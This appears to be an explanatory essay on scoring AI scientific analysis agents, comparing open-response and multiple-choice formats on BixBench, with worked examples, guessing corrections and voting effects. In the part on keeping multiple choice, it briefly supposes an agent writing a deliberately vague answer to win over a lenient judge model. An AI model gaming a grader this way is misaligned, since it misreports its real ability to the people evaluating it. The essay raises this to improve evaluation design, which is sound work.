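# Multiple-choice and open-response evaluation of AI scientific analysis: what each format can and cannot show

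## Scientific analysis agents and the two ways of scoring them

A scientific analysis agent is a language model that answers questions about data by writing and running code. It receives a question and a folder of files, runs code, reads the output and decides what to run next until it has an answer. Developers measure how good these agents are with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The two common scoring formats are open response, in which the agent must produce the answer itself, and multiple choice, in which the score depends on a choice from a short list of options. The same analysis can fail under one format and pass under the other, so the format affects what we can conclude from a score about an agent's ability to do science.

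Scientific analysis agents already search the literature, propose hypotheses, run analysis code and assemble reports (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *PersonaScienceBench*). *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from biology. An agent named Robin proposed a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, over repeated rounds of laboratory work. Another, Kosmos, produced seven discoveries, three of which independently reproduced findings that were unpublished or available only as preprints. Koch and colleagues work at Edison Scientific, the company behind Kosmos. Their paper also cites stress tests in which agents made up claims, handled uncertainty badly, or wrote a plan but failed to turn it into a working analysis.

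*Speak to a Protein* (Navarro, Torrens-Fontanals et al., 2025) describes the simple loop behind these agents. The model issues a tool call, the surrounding software runs the tool, and the output goes into the model's next turn. This repeats until the task is complete.

### One question, from data files to an answer

Researchers have compared the two formats most directly on BixBench, a set of 205 computational biology questions from the research organisation FutureHouse and its collaborators. BixBench groups its questions into "capsules". According to DeepAutonomy's *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), a capsule contains a biological hypothesis or finding, the input data, the analysis code, the conclusions and several gradable questions. Published accounts give either 61 or 54 capsules, with 54 being the figure for version 1.5 of the benchmark.

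One of the questions, which *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) quotes in a short form, makes a good running example: of the genes differentially expressed in strain 97, what percentage are also differentially expressed in strain 99? The strains are laboratory variants of a bacterium with certain signalling genes deleted. A gene is "differentially expressed" in a variant when the cells make reliably more or less RNA from it than the reference strain does. The percentage therefore measures how much of strain 97's change in gene expression also occurs in strain 99.

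The paper's appendix has what appears to be the full version of the same question, and it is much more exacting. A gene counts only if its change exceeds 1.5 on a logarithmic scale in either direction and it meets a 5% limit on the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among flagged genes. The genes must also be shared with strain 99 "and not in any other strain". To answer, an agent has to work out which samples belong to which strain, fit a statistical model that compares each variant with the reference, apply both thresholds, build a gene list for each strain, intersect the lists, and divide.

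The last steps of the analysis are simple arithmetic. In a separate experiment on the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, for instance, *Mutation of Pseudomonas aeruginosa lasI/rhlI diminishes its cytotoxicity* reports that deleting one signalling gene reduced the expression of 270 other genes and deleting two reduced the expression of 208. The two lists shared 175 genes, or 65% of the first list. The difficult part is the earlier step of deciding which genes belong on the lists.

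The agent that Weidener and colleagues built splits this work into named stages. A planning stage sets one small goal, such as reading the sample table. A coding stage writes a program for that goal, and an execution stage runs it. If the program crashes, the error message goes back to the coding stage, which can retry a fixed number of times. An observation stage then extracts facts from the output, and a reflection stage adds them to a store of knowledge that the planning stage reads before setting the next goal. When the planning stage marks the task as finished or abandons it, an answering stage writes the reply, which was 48.9% for the strain 97 question.

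### How the answer becomes a mark

The answer that a benchmark counts as correct is called the *key*. Here the key is 10.6%, so the agent's reply of 48.9% was wrong. In the open-response regime of BixBench, a second language model, called a *judge model*, compares the agent's reply with the key and marks it right or wrong, with no partial credit.

Some of the answer keys are ranges (one odds ratio must fall between 1.50 and 1.54), and the judge model must handle those too. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) made small changes to the judge's instructions when porting BixBench to its own software, so that the judge would accept range answers reliably.

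BixBench also has two multiple-choice regimes. Each question has four substantive options, of which one is correct and three are wrong answers called *distractors*. For the strain 97 question, the options are 31.8%, 0.9%, 10.6% and 29.8%. One regime adds an *abstention option*, "insufficient information to answer the question". The other, called *forced choice*, leaves it out, so the agent must choose one of the four substantive options. The *chance level* is the expected score from picking at random, which is 1/K with K options. It is 25% in forced choice and 20% with the abstention option.

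In this multiple-choice format, the agent never sees the options. It does its analysis and writes a free answer exactly as in open response, and then another language model, the *mapping model*, receives the list of options and converts the agent's work into one of them. LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions that *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* also covers, uses a more common arrangement. The agent sees the options along with a scientific figure and writes a letter into a file, and a program checks whether the letter matches the correct one.

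So a BixBench multiple-choice score depends on two models working in sequence. The capsule with the strain 97 question shows how much the mapping model can affect the score. The table lists the capsule's five questions as Weidener and colleagues report them, with the correct answers in bold.

| The question asks for | Options | Agent's own answer | Mapped to, with abstention | Mapped to, forced choice |
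|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of strain 97's genes also changed in strain 99 and nowhere else | 31.8%, 0.9%, **10.6%**, 29.8% | 48.9% | Insufficient information | 29.8% |
| Number of genes changed only in strain 98 | 464, **166**, 190, 137 | 161 | Insufficient information | **166** |
| Number of genes with a very low dispersion estimate | **7**, 6, 8, 9 | 3 | Insufficient information | 6 |
| Share of genes changed in just one of strains 97 and 98 | 12.4%, 4.8%, 15.7%, **8.1%** | 6.8% | Insufficient information | 4.8% |
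| Number of genes changed in a single mutant but not in the double mutant | 156, 512, **397**, 89 | 436 | Insufficient information | 512 |

The agent got none of the five right in open response. It also got none right with the abstention option, because the mapping model abstained every time, even though the agent had given a number in each case. In forced choice it got one right, when the mapping model matched its answer of 161 to the option 166.

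In the forced-choice column, the mapping model also did not always choose the option nearest to the agent's number. It chose 29.8 for 48.9, although 31.8 was closer, 4.8 for 6.8, although 8.1 was closer, and 512 for 436, although 397 was closer. A nearest-number rule would have matched the key on three of the five questions, tripling the agent's score on this capsule without any change to its answers. Five questions from one capsule are too few to estimate how often this happens across the benchmark, but they show that a forced-choice mark here can depend on a choice the agent did not make.

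### What the mapping model gets to read

There are two versions of the mapping step, and they measure different things.

In the original BixBench procedure, the mapping model receives the options, the agent's final answer and the executed notebook, which records all the code the agent ran and the output it produced. *CoRefine* (Jin, Tanno and colleagues, 2026) describes the same order, in which the data come first, then the notebook, then an option chosen in light of the notebook. Weidener and colleagues removed the notebook, so their mapping model receives only the agent's final answer and the options.

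They withhold the notebook from the mapping model because notebooks vary from run to run, and when the model reads them, that variation affects which option it chooses. Withholding the notebook also makes the evaluation easier to reproduce and closer to how other groups run the benchmark publicly. But they acknowledge that this changes what the score means, since it now reflects "response-option consistency" more than whether the analysis supports the chosen option. They recommend treating their multiple-choice results as an auxiliary diagnostic.

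The difference is clearest when the agent's final answer is wrong or missing. Suppose an agent builds the correct gene lists for strains 97 and 99 but then divides by the wrong total. A mapping model with the notebook could find the lists, detect the error and choose 10.6%. The agent would then get credit for a mostly sound analysis, though part of that credit would belong to the mapping model for correcting the calculation. Without the notebook, the mapping model could only compare the agent's wrong percentage with the four options and choose the one that looks most similar.

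Another BixBench question shows how an agent can be marked correct for an answer that contradicts the answer key. The question concerns a trial of the BCG vaccine in healthcare workers, grouped by number of patients seen, and asks in which group the severity of COVID-19 differed significantly between vaccine and placebo. The agent answered that no group showed a significant difference, but the correct answer in the key is the group that saw 1 to 50 patients. The mapping model had to pick a group and picked that one, so the agent was marked correct. With the notebook, the mapping model could at least have looked up which group came closest to significance, and its choice would then have been based on something the agent had computed.

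Multiple-choice scores from the two versions are therefore not on the same scale. Weidener and colleagues warn that their procedure does not strictly replicate the original, yet their charts show their agent's multiple-choice results beside figures for other models from the original BixBench paper. Some of the gap in those charts could come from the mapping step, but we can't tell how much without running both versions on the same answers. Their open-response results do not have this problem, because scoring them doesn't involve a mapping model.

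### Agent benchmarks, exams, and what a score is evidence for

BixBench is an *agent benchmark*. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) defines these as benchmarks that give an agent an environment and a set of tools, let it act over several rounds, and have it produce an outcome with no fixed structure. Much of what people believe about multiple choice in AI comes instead from exam-style benchmarks, where a model answers questions and has no data to analyse.

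The best-known scientific exam of this sort is GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard to look up. Skilled non-specialists scored 34% with web access and at least half an hour per question, while people with or working towards a doctorate in the field scored 65%. Models have since far exceeded both scores. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a results page for the hardest 198 questions, lists the leading model at 95.45% as of September 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new releases. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* calls GPQA "clearly saturated" and counts it among a generation of tests that were text-only, easy to grade and quick to take.

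What a benchmark tests depends on how people run it as well as on its questions. Jin and colleagues gave models BixBench questions with the answer options but no data files, notebook or way to run code. Used this way, BixBench tests background knowledge of bioinformatics, plus whatever a model can infer from the wording. Background knowledge doesn't include the overlap between two gene lists from one particular experiment, so a correct answer to the strain 97 question under those conditions would be weak evidence of skill at analysis.

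At the other extreme, a benchmark can omit short answers. BixBench3, from Koch and colleagues, has agents rebuild the analyses of 20 published studies from raw data, and a program compares the 138 files they must produce with the files from the original papers. Scoring therefore requires neither answer options nor a judge model. However, the instructions must specify which methods to use, because an agent that chose a different but equally valid method could produce files that do not match.

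This issue is called *construct validity*, the extent to which a score is good evidence about a construct, which is an ability that nobody can measure directly. Here the construct is competence at analysing scientific data. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found evidence for construct validity in only 53.4% of the articles. Of the benchmarks, 40.0% used multiple choice at least in part, 46.4% used free responses, and 17.1% used judge models.

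One classical check is convergence, meaning that separate measurements of the same ability should agree to some degree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces this idea to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955). If open response and forced choice both measure competence at analysis, agents that do well on one should do well on the other. Agreement is weaker evidence in BixBench than elsewhere, though, because both scores start from the same free answer and so share most of their errors.

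*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* splits the requirement into two conditions that are easier to check on a single question. Under *task validity*, an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Under *outcome validity*, it gets a positive mark if and only if it succeeded at the task. The forced-choice version of the vaccine question violates outcome validity because the agent failed the task but got a positive mark. The gene count that changed from 161 to 166 is harder to judge. Open response gave no credit for a count about 3% below the key, while forced choice gave full credit. Neither mark shows whether the agent missed the five genes by mistake or because it chose reasonable settings that differed from the reference analysis.

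## The argument that open answers are closer to real analysis

The argument for open response is that it resembles a researcher's work more closely than multiple choice does. A biologist with the strain 97 question has a folder of sequencing data and no list of candidate percentages. She has to choose a statistical method, run it, notice if something went wrong, and state a number. Because open response asks an agent to work in a similar way, it should better predict how well the agent will analyse new data.

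Weidener and colleagues call open response "the closest approximation to real-world scientific analysis", because in real analysis nobody supplies candidate answers and success depends on carrying out and justifying the whole analysis. This gives them a second reason, besides the missing notebook, to treat multiple-choice scores as "auxiliary diagnostics". However, BixBench does not score the justification, so an agent that reports the right percentage but justifies it poorly still gets full credit.

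Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić (2026) take a similar position in *HEUREKABENCH*. They build benchmark questions from published studies and the code behind them, and their first set, in single-cell biology, has 50 open questions and 50 multiple-choice ones. They treat the open questions as the primary measure because research "rarely offers fixed alternatives", and because an agent that sees options can find the answer by recognition or elimination. They use the multiple-choice questions as a "lightweight proxy" for quick checks during agent development. This division is sensible because a developer checking whether a change broke something mostly needs a fast answer.

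Another argument is that people seldom ask language models to do what multiple-choice tests require. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, estimate that only 7.2% of the requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations ask the model to evaluate or compare something, yet 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 were multiple choice. The conversations come from early chatbot use, so this evidence supports the case about scientific analysis only indirectly.

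### Producing an answer and separating it from wrong ones

Realism alone doesn't show that the format matters, because a less realistic test could still rank agents in the same order. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) add to the argument in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* by showing that answering multiple-choice questions and answering open questions are different tasks.

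Let Q be a question and A_Q the set of all its correct answers, including different ways of writing the same answer. In open response, the model sees only Q and produces a response R, and the grader decides whether R is in A_Q. For the strain 97 question, A_Q includes "10.6%" and "0.106".

In multiple choice, the model sees Q with one member a of A_Q and several distractors from outside A_Q. It is marked correct if it picks a, so it only has to distinguish a from the distractors, and it can use any difference between them, even one unrelated to the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a model that saw the options without the question, and it still scored well above chance on several popular benchmarks.

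Choosing among listed answers can be easier than producing one, even for a model that does the analysis honestly. Suppose an agent uses a crude statistical method on the strain 97 question and finds an overlap of about 15%. A grader would mark that wrong in open response, but in multiple choice the closest option is the correct answer, 10.6%. The next options below and above it are 0.9% and 29.8%, so an agent that picks the nearest number would earn the mark with any result between 5.75% and 20.2%. The options for the dispersion question in the same capsule are consecutive whole numbers, so the agent's count has to be exactly right. How much easier multiple choice makes a question can therefore depend on how far apart the question writer happened to place the distractors.

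Options can also work as feedback in benchmarks that show them to the agent, such as LAB-Bench. If an agent computes 48.9% and that isn't an option, the mismatch shows that something has gone wrong, and the agent can try other settings until a result matches an option. A biologist doing a real analysis has no such list to check against. Chandak and colleagues saw this pattern in models answering exam questions. The models typically first solved the problem without using the options, and if their answer matched none of them, they tried again or went through the options one by one.

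*Verification* is a third task, between choosing an answer and producing one. The model is shown one option at a time and must label it correct or incorrect, and it gets the mark only if it accepts the key and rejects every distractor. Chandak and colleagues imagine a perfect solver for each task and conclude that verification is strictly harder than choosing. A perfect verifier could pass any multiple-choice test by checking each option and picking the one it accepts. A perfect chooser could not verify, because it relies on the guarantee that one of the options is right and has nothing to compare a single wrong answer with.

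Whether producing is harder than verifying depends on how many correct answers there are:

- **With one correct answer**, a perfect producer can verify by generating the answer and comparing. A perfect verifier that had to produce an answer might need to test an enormous number of candidates, growing exponentially with the length of the answer.
- **With many correct answers**, producing gets easier. If S is the set of all possible responses, a verifier that draws responses at random needs |S|/|A_Q| tries on average, which is small when a large share of responses are correct.

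An open question that asks for one gene that changes in strain 97 could have hundreds of correct answers. An agent could name the most obvious one, whereas a multiple-choice version might make it judge a borderline gene, in which case the open version would be easier. The BixBench questions in the strain 97 capsule instead ask for one particular number each. Checking a proposed answer of 10.6% is no easier than producing one, because the agent has to run the analysis to see whether it gives 10.6%. Showing the options one at a time would stop an agent from comparing them, but the agent would still have a number to aim for.

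Real models are not perfect solvers, and a model can be good at producing correct answers but bad at recognising them. Balepur and colleagues treat these as separate skills and cite evidence that models are inconsistent between them. The formal argument shows that a multiple-choice score is not a direct measure of the ability to produce an answer, but it doesn't prove that every model will score higher on multiple choice.

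### Messick's two threats to validity

Both formats are open to two major threats to construct validity that the psychologist Samuel Messick described in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). In *construct under-representation*, a test leaves out important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, scores rise or fall for reasons unrelated to that ability. Messick called the upward kind irrelevant easiness, as when clues in the format give the answer away, and the downward kind irrelevant difficulty, as when a test of subject knowledge uses prose that weak readers can't follow. He held that both threats are present in all assessments.

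Multiple choice under-represents analysis because the test-taker never has to produce an answer without seeing candidates. Balepur and colleagues add, from education research, that multiple-choice questions mainly test recalling, understanding and applying knowledge, and that it is hard to write ones that test analysing, evaluating or creating. Guessing, clues in the options, and the forced mapping that earned the agent a mark on the BCG vaccine question also make the test easier for reasons unrelated to analytical skill.

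Multiple-choice questions can also be difficult for reasons unrelated to science. Balepur and colleagues review studies in which models changed their answers when researchers reordered the options or replaced the letters A, B and C with other symbols. One proposed explanation is that a model can identify the right answer but fail to connect it to the right letter. Such a model's multiple-choice score would understate its scientific ability.

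An open answer that is a single number leaves out how the agent interpreted the result, how uncertain it was and why it chose its method. As Messick pointed out, long, realistic tasks also take so much time that a test can include only a few, which makes it harder to generalise from the score. BixBench draws several questions from each capsule, so it samples far fewer separate analyses than the number of questions suggests.

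Open-response scores can be too low because the answer key assumes an unstated convention or the grader rejects a correct answer, and too high because the grader accepts a vague one. An agent may also remember the published study behind a question, which would inflate its score in either format. Panigrahi and colleagues used only papers from 2024 and 2025 to reduce this risk, but they say this helps only partially.

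The argument for realism is an old one in testing. Messick (1996), in *Validity and Washback in Language Testing*, recounts that American school reformers once had great hope for replacing multiple choice with "authentic" and "direct" tests of performance. Messick (1992), in *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments*, had already called those two words "promissory validity claims". The first implies that a test leaves out nothing important, the second implies that nothing irrelevant affects the results, and both claims need evidence.

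Weidener and colleagues report that, on a BixBench capsule about chemical marks on RNA, their agent reproduced all six reference values, a rival agent called K-Dense Analyst reproduced four, and GPT-5 reproduced none. They take this as a sign that their agent scores higher because it structures the data correctly and runs the right statistics, not because it picks up clues in the options. However, this is only one capsule, and the agents wrote their answers freely, so the result is stronger evidence about the open-response score than about the multiple-choice scores.

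### The case for keeping multiple choice

A program can score a multiple-choice answer by comparing the chosen letter with the key. This requires no interpretation, so two laboratories that mark the same letters will get the same score. Open answers usually need a person or a judge model to grade them, and both make mistakes. Chandak and colleagues favour open answers, but they accept that multiple choice is more reliable for what it measures, and that language models have only recently become good enough at comparing a free answer with a reference.

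The other big advantage of multiple choice used to be its low cost, but that now matters less. Chandak and colleagues found that using a model to grade open answers cost no more in total than multiple choice, partly because models wrote longer responses when they saw options. For an analysis agent that writes and runs many programs, grading one short reply is likely to be a small part of the total cost anyway.

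Multiple choice is also hard to game with vagueness, because the agent must choose a single letter. In an open-response test, an agent could write that the overlap is "probably near 10%, though possibly closer to 30%", and a lenient judge model might accept it. Chandak and colleagues did not test how well their graders resist such tricks. They suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside open ones, to raise suspicion about any model that does well only when another model grades it.

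BixBench gives up much of this advantage, because its mapping model can make mistakes just as a judge model can.

Test-takers can also see from the options what kind of answer is wanted. Chandak and colleagues found that many multiple-choice questions are too loosely worded to answer without them. Keeping only the questions that were specific enough and had a single correct answer removed more than half of them, and the rest were skewed towards science and engineering. Deleting the options from an existing benchmark therefore changes its mix of subjects as well as its format.

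Another claim is that choosing between answers is itself part of science. For example, the question of whether a drug shrinks a tumour by killing cells or by stopping them from dividing already contains two candidate answers. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that forced choice tests whether an analysis gives enough basis for "choosing among competing hypotheses, even when confidence is imperfect".

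*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in battery research. When a simulation predicts that a new solid material will conduct ions well, a researcher checks, before making it, whether the prediction is a side effect of the simulation's assumptions and whether the boundaries between crystal grains would ruin the material's performance in practice. Each check compares competing explanations. A multiple-choice question could list those explanations and test whether an agent can use data to decide between them.

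This defence only works if the options are competing explanations. Choosing between 31.8% and 29.8% is different from choosing between two theories about a bacterium. Panigrahi and colleagues get closer by asking for distractors that reflect plausible misreadings of the data or common errors of analysis. Even then, a researcher usually has to come up with the rival explanations herself, and the true one may not be on her list. Multiple choice can test how well someone decides between stated hypotheses, but not how well they come up with them.

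Balepur and colleagues think many of the remaining faults can be repaired, and they borrow most of their repairs from education:

- **Writing rules** help question writers catch ambiguous questions and questions with no correct option. Having the same source write every option in the same way also keeps the style from giving away the key.
- **Negative marking** subtracts points for wrong answers and lets the test-taker abstain, which discourages guessing.
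- **Contrast sets** pair two questions that have the same options but different keys. A model that ignores the question can't get both right. A BixBench pair could ask about strain 97's overlap with strain 98 and then with strain 99, with both percentages among the options.
- **Item response theory** is a statistical method that estimates each model's skill together with each question's difficulty and its power to tell strong models from weak ones. If only the weakest model gets a question right, a simple count of successes makes the question look hard. Item response theory shows that it is probably faulty.

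These repairs improve the questions, but the model still only has to choose an answer. To make it produce one, Balepur and colleagues recommend short answers without options, or a format in which the model picks an option and then explains its choice. They would keep multiple choice for testing comprehension and the checking of objective facts. They consider the main alternative, having people or models rate free responses to typical user requests, hard to extend to every subject, hard to reproduce and easy to game. Their explanation format would bring back some of these problems, since someone has to grade the explanations.

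### How realistic a single short answer is

The realism argument also counts against BixBench's version of open response. The argument rests partly on the premise that researchers choose their own methods, but the full strain 97 question specifies the thresholds and the comparison. Panigrahi and colleagues criticise BixBench on these grounds, quoting a question about how many microRNAs, a type of small RNA, remain significant after a named statistical correction. They argue that a real co-scientist should plan that calculation on its own as one step in a larger analysis.

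Vaguer questions would be more realistic, but marking them against a single numerical key would be less fair. Weidener and colleagues point out that if a question doesn't fix the statistical conventions, a defensible analysis can produce a different number and get marked wrong.

Panigrahi and colleagues use open questions that deliberately allow several routes to the answer, which is not a single number. One example is what changes in the expression of cytokines, a group of signalling proteins, occur in ageing muscle. A judge model breaks the agent's reply and the reference answer into separate facts and rates the reply from 1 to 5. The top rating requires every fact in the reference and no contradictions, and extra findings don't lower the rating unless they conflict with the reference. This is much more like assessing the results section of a paper, but the judge model has to decide far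 more than whether two percentages match.

Even an open-response question ends when the agent replies. Bisht and colleagues object that research takes more than one exchange, because each answer changes the next question and the goals shift over weeks or months. Removing the answer options changes only the form of the response, which is one part of realism. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the form of the response, the number of steps in a task and the number of interactions with the evaluator as separate features of a test.

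A more realistic test would also have to examine how an agent handles evidence during the analysis. Bisht and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs across eight scientific fields, in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised their beliefs in response to a refutation in only 26% of cases. An agent that ignored some of its evidence could still arrive at 10.6% and would then get full marks in either format.

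## How much of a multiple-choice score guessing can explain

With four options, an agent that learns nothing from the data will still pick the right one about a quarter of the time. A simple formula estimates how many marks an agent gains by guessing. For BixBench, the formula predicts most of the gap between the published open-response and forced-choice scores. The individual questions show, however, that many of the extra marks came from near misses in the open responses rather than from random picks.

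### The guessing formula

Suppose an agent truly solves a share k of the questions and picks at random among K options on the rest. It gets all of the solved questions right, and it gets one in K of the others right. Its expected score s is:

s = k + (1 − k)/K

For example, if an agent solves 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 60, it gets about 15 of those right and scores about 55%.

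Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of k from a known score, which testers call the correction for guessing:

k = (s − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K)

Corrected for guessing, a score of 55% on four-option questions becomes (0.55 − 0.25)/0.75, or 40%. Subtracting 1/(K − 1) of a mark for each wrong answer on a K-option question has the same effect. On 100 four-option questions, 55 right answers and 45 wrong ones give 55 − 45/3, or 40 marks. Negative marking, one of the repairs that Balepur and colleagues borrow from education, uses this penalty when random guessing is meant to gain nothing on average.

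The correction relies on some strong assumptions: that the agent either solves a question completely or knows nothing about it, that a solved question always earns the mark, that the agent answers every question, and that a guess is equally likely to land on any option.

Partial knowledge violates the first and last of these assumptions. Suppose an agent can't finish the strain 97 analysis, but a rough gene list shows that the overlap is far below 29.8% or 31.8%. That leaves 0.9% and 10.6%, so a guess between them has a 50% chance of being right. An agent that ruled out two of the four options on every question and guessed between the rest would score about 50%. The corrected score would then imply that the agent had solved a third of the questions, when it had solved none.

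Good distractors can lower a score below chance. If a question writer includes the number that a common mistake produces, an agent that makes the mistake will pick that number rather than guess. A score of 20% on four-option questions gives a corrected score of about −7%, which cannot be a share of questions solved. Clues in the options, which a later section covers, can instead make guesses better than random.

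### Applying the formula to BixBench

Weidener and colleagues report that their agent scored 48.8% in open response and 64.4% in forced choice, or 100 and 132 of the 205 questions. If the agent solved only the 100 questions it answered correctly in open response, random picks among four options on the other 105 would add about 26 correct answers, for a predicted forced-choice score of 61.6%. Guessing alone could therefore produce 12.8 points of the 15.6-point gap between the formats.

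The remaining 2.8 points amount to about six questions and could be luck, since an agent guessing on 105 questions would do at least this well about one time in eight. Correcting the forced-choice score for guessing gives 52.5%, which is 3.7 points above the open-response score.

The prediction depends on the number of options, which is four in forced choice. Counting the abstention option as a fifth would give a prediction of 59.0% and make guessing appear to explain only 10.2 points of the gap.

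The formula fits the early models on BixBench about as well. Navarro and colleagues put the open-response scores of frontier models on the original benchmark near 17%. If Claude solved 17% of the questions, the formula predicts a forced-choice score of 37.8%, and the charts in Weidener and colleagues' paper show 40%.

The table adds a recent system, Bioinfoysis, which DeepAutonomy reports at 82.4% in open response.

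| Agent | Open response | Predicted with 4 options | Predicted with 5 options | Reported forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, early BixBench result | about 17% | 37.8% | 33.6% | 40% |
| Weidener and colleagues' agent | 48.8% | 61.6% | 59.0% | 64.4% |
| Bioinfoysis | 82.4% | 86.8% | 86.0% | none |

Guessing adds less to the scores of better agents, because they have fewer unsolved questions to guess on. With four options, it adds almost 21 points for an agent that solves 17% of the questions, but only about 4 points for one that solves 82.4%. Forced choice therefore makes weak agents look closer to strong ones. Weidener and colleagues' agent scored almost three times as high as the early models in open response, but 1.6 times as high as Claude in forced choice.

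These comparisons are only a consistency check, because the early results come from the original mapping procedure, while Weidener and colleagues' results come from their version without the notebook. The groups may also have combined repeated runs differently.

One other published result fits the guessing formula less well. Edison Analysis, a commercial agent, scored 46% in forced choice. DeepAutonomy lists it among earlier systems with BixBench accuracies between 30.0% and 42.4%, for which the formula predicts forced-choice scores between 47.5% and 56.8%. Edison's score is slightly below that range, but the figures come from different reports and may describe different versions of the agent.

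Jin and colleagues' test without data files also gives direct evidence that guesses on BixBench are not uniform. Qwen3-32B scored 38.5%, using a vote over 32 sampled answers per question. Random picking on 205 four-option questions should score between about 19% and 31% in 95% of attempts, so 38.5% is well above chance.

Replacing 25% with 38.5% in the formula raises the predicted score for Weidener and colleagues' agent to 68.5%, above its reported 64.4%. This prediction is probably too high, because the agent likely solved many of the questions that a model can answer without data anyway, and those it failed to solve would be harder to guess. The reported score lies between the two predictions.

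### Near misses and the nearest option

The formula assumes that an agent has no answer to the questions it fails to solve and guesses at random, but an agent that has run an analysis usually has an answer, even if it is wrong. It can still get the question right if the correct option is the one closest to its wrong answer, as the strain 97 options showed.

Suppose the correct answer is 42.5% and the options are 22.5%, 32.5%, 42.5% and 52.5%. An agent that picks the option closest to its own result will be marked correct if that result is between 37.5% and 47.5%, the halfway points to the neighboring options. It can therefore be off by up to 5 percentage points, or about 12% of the true value. If the correct answer were 52.5%, the highest option, there would be no upper limit, and an agent that calculated 90% would be marked correct.

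The spacing between answer options can affect the score more than the agent's skill does. Suppose an agent's results are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of 5 points, and it picks the option nearest its result. If the correct option is in the middle, the agent would choose it 68% of the time when the options are ten points apart, but only 16% of the time when they are two points apart. The correction for guessing can't remove this difference, because the agent isn't guessing.

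Weidener and colleagues' appendix, which prints the agent's answers beside the options, shows how often this happened. Forced choice added a net 32 correct answers. In about half of those 32, the agent's own number was within 10% of the key:

- The agent counted 268 patients with complete data, and the key was 267.
- It calculated a change in gene expression of 3.87 on a logarithmic scale, and the key was 3.83.
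- It found 101,853 single-letter DNA variants in a bacterial sample, and the key was 101,817.

Some other matches were much looser. The agent found 525 differentially expressed genes in a cancer drug experiment where the key was 677. The next option up was 955, so the mapping model could reasonably have chosen 677 for any count below 816. In another question, the agent reported that 215 samples stayed in the same cluster. The key, 160 to 180, was the closest match because it was the highest range offered.

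At least one mark came from a question whose options didn't fit it. As printed in the appendix, the question asks how many oxidative-stress pathways appear among the top 20, but all four options are decimals below 0.001. The agent answered 1, and the mapping model chose 0.000425, the option listed as correct.

A definite wrong answer can also lead the mapping model away from the key. In one question, the agent counted 1,764 differentially expressed genes. The key was 2,118, but the mapping model picked a distractor, 1,766. Excluding near misses, the agent's wrong answers were marked correct in forced choice a little under 20% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random picking. There were roughly 90 such answers, so the difference could be due to chance.

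The formula comes close to the right total for BixBench partly by coincidence, because near misses earned more marks than random picks would have and the other wrong answers earned slightly fewer. The agent never guessed among the options because it never saw them. The closest cases to a pure guess are those where the agent replied "Cannot be determined from the data" and the mapping model had to choose an option anyway.

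A scientist might well accept an answer of 268 patients instead of 267. To allow for such cases, Weidener and colleagues recommend that benchmarks state numerical tolerances and list answers that differ only by a defensible convention. A tolerance of 2%, for example, would apply to every question, whatever its distractors.

### The loss of precision

If every agent guessed at random on the questions it couldn't solve, multiple choice would still rank agents correctly on average, because s rises with k. But guessing adds noise, so it takes more questions to tell two agents apart.

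The standard error measures how much a score would typically change if researchers drew a new set of similar questions. For a score of p on n independent questions, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. The open-response score of k = 0.488 on 205 questions has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points.

The predicted forced-choice score of 61.6% has a slightly smaller standard error, 3.4 points. But estimating k from that score means dividing by 0.75, which raises the standard error to 4.5 points.

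Precision improves only with the square root of the number of questions, so matching open response would take (4.5/3.5)² times as many questions. That is about 1.7 times, or roughly 345 questions instead of 205. In general, the multiplier is:

s/(k(1 − 1/K))

Multiple-choice tests need the most extra items when agents are weak. At k = 0.17, a four-option test needs about three times as many items to match open response, compared with 1.4 times as many at k = 0.824. More options would help, but good distractors are hard to write.

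Suppose two agents solve 45% and 50% of the questions. Their scores differ by 5 points on average in open response but only 3.75 points in forced choice, while the noise in the difference stays almost the same. Neither format could reliably separate these two agents with 205 questions, but the weaker one would score higher more often in forced choice.

The real uncertainty in both formats is larger than these figures, because questions from the same capsule are not independent. An agent that misreads a sample table can get all of that capsule's questions wrong.

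These calculations also assume that the open-response marks are correct. An unreliable judge model would add errors and could reduce the advantage.

### Voting over repeated runs

Agents give different answers on different runs, so researchers sometimes run an agent several times on each question and score the most common answer. This is called *majority voting*, although the winning answer often doesn't need a majority. It can raise or lower a score without changing the agent.

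Consider a four-option question that an agent gets right in 40% of its runs. Its score over five runs depends on what happens in the other 60%:

- **If the wrong runs scatter evenly** over the three distractors, the key usually needs only two or three votes to win. With ties broken at random, voting raises the chance of a correct answer from 40% to about 51%.
- **If the wrong runs all agree** on the same distractor, the key needs at least three of the five votes. Voting lowers the chance of a correct answer to about 32%.

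Voting therefore helps an agent whose mistakes are random and hurts one that makes the same mistake every time. It doesn't help pure guessing, because the winner of a vote over five random picks is no more likely to be the key than a single pick. But it does magnify a slight lean towards the key. If a model picks the key 31% of the time and each distractor 23% of the time, a vote over five runs picks the key about 35% of the time, and a larger vote would pick it more often. This may partly explain why Qwen3-32B did so well without data.

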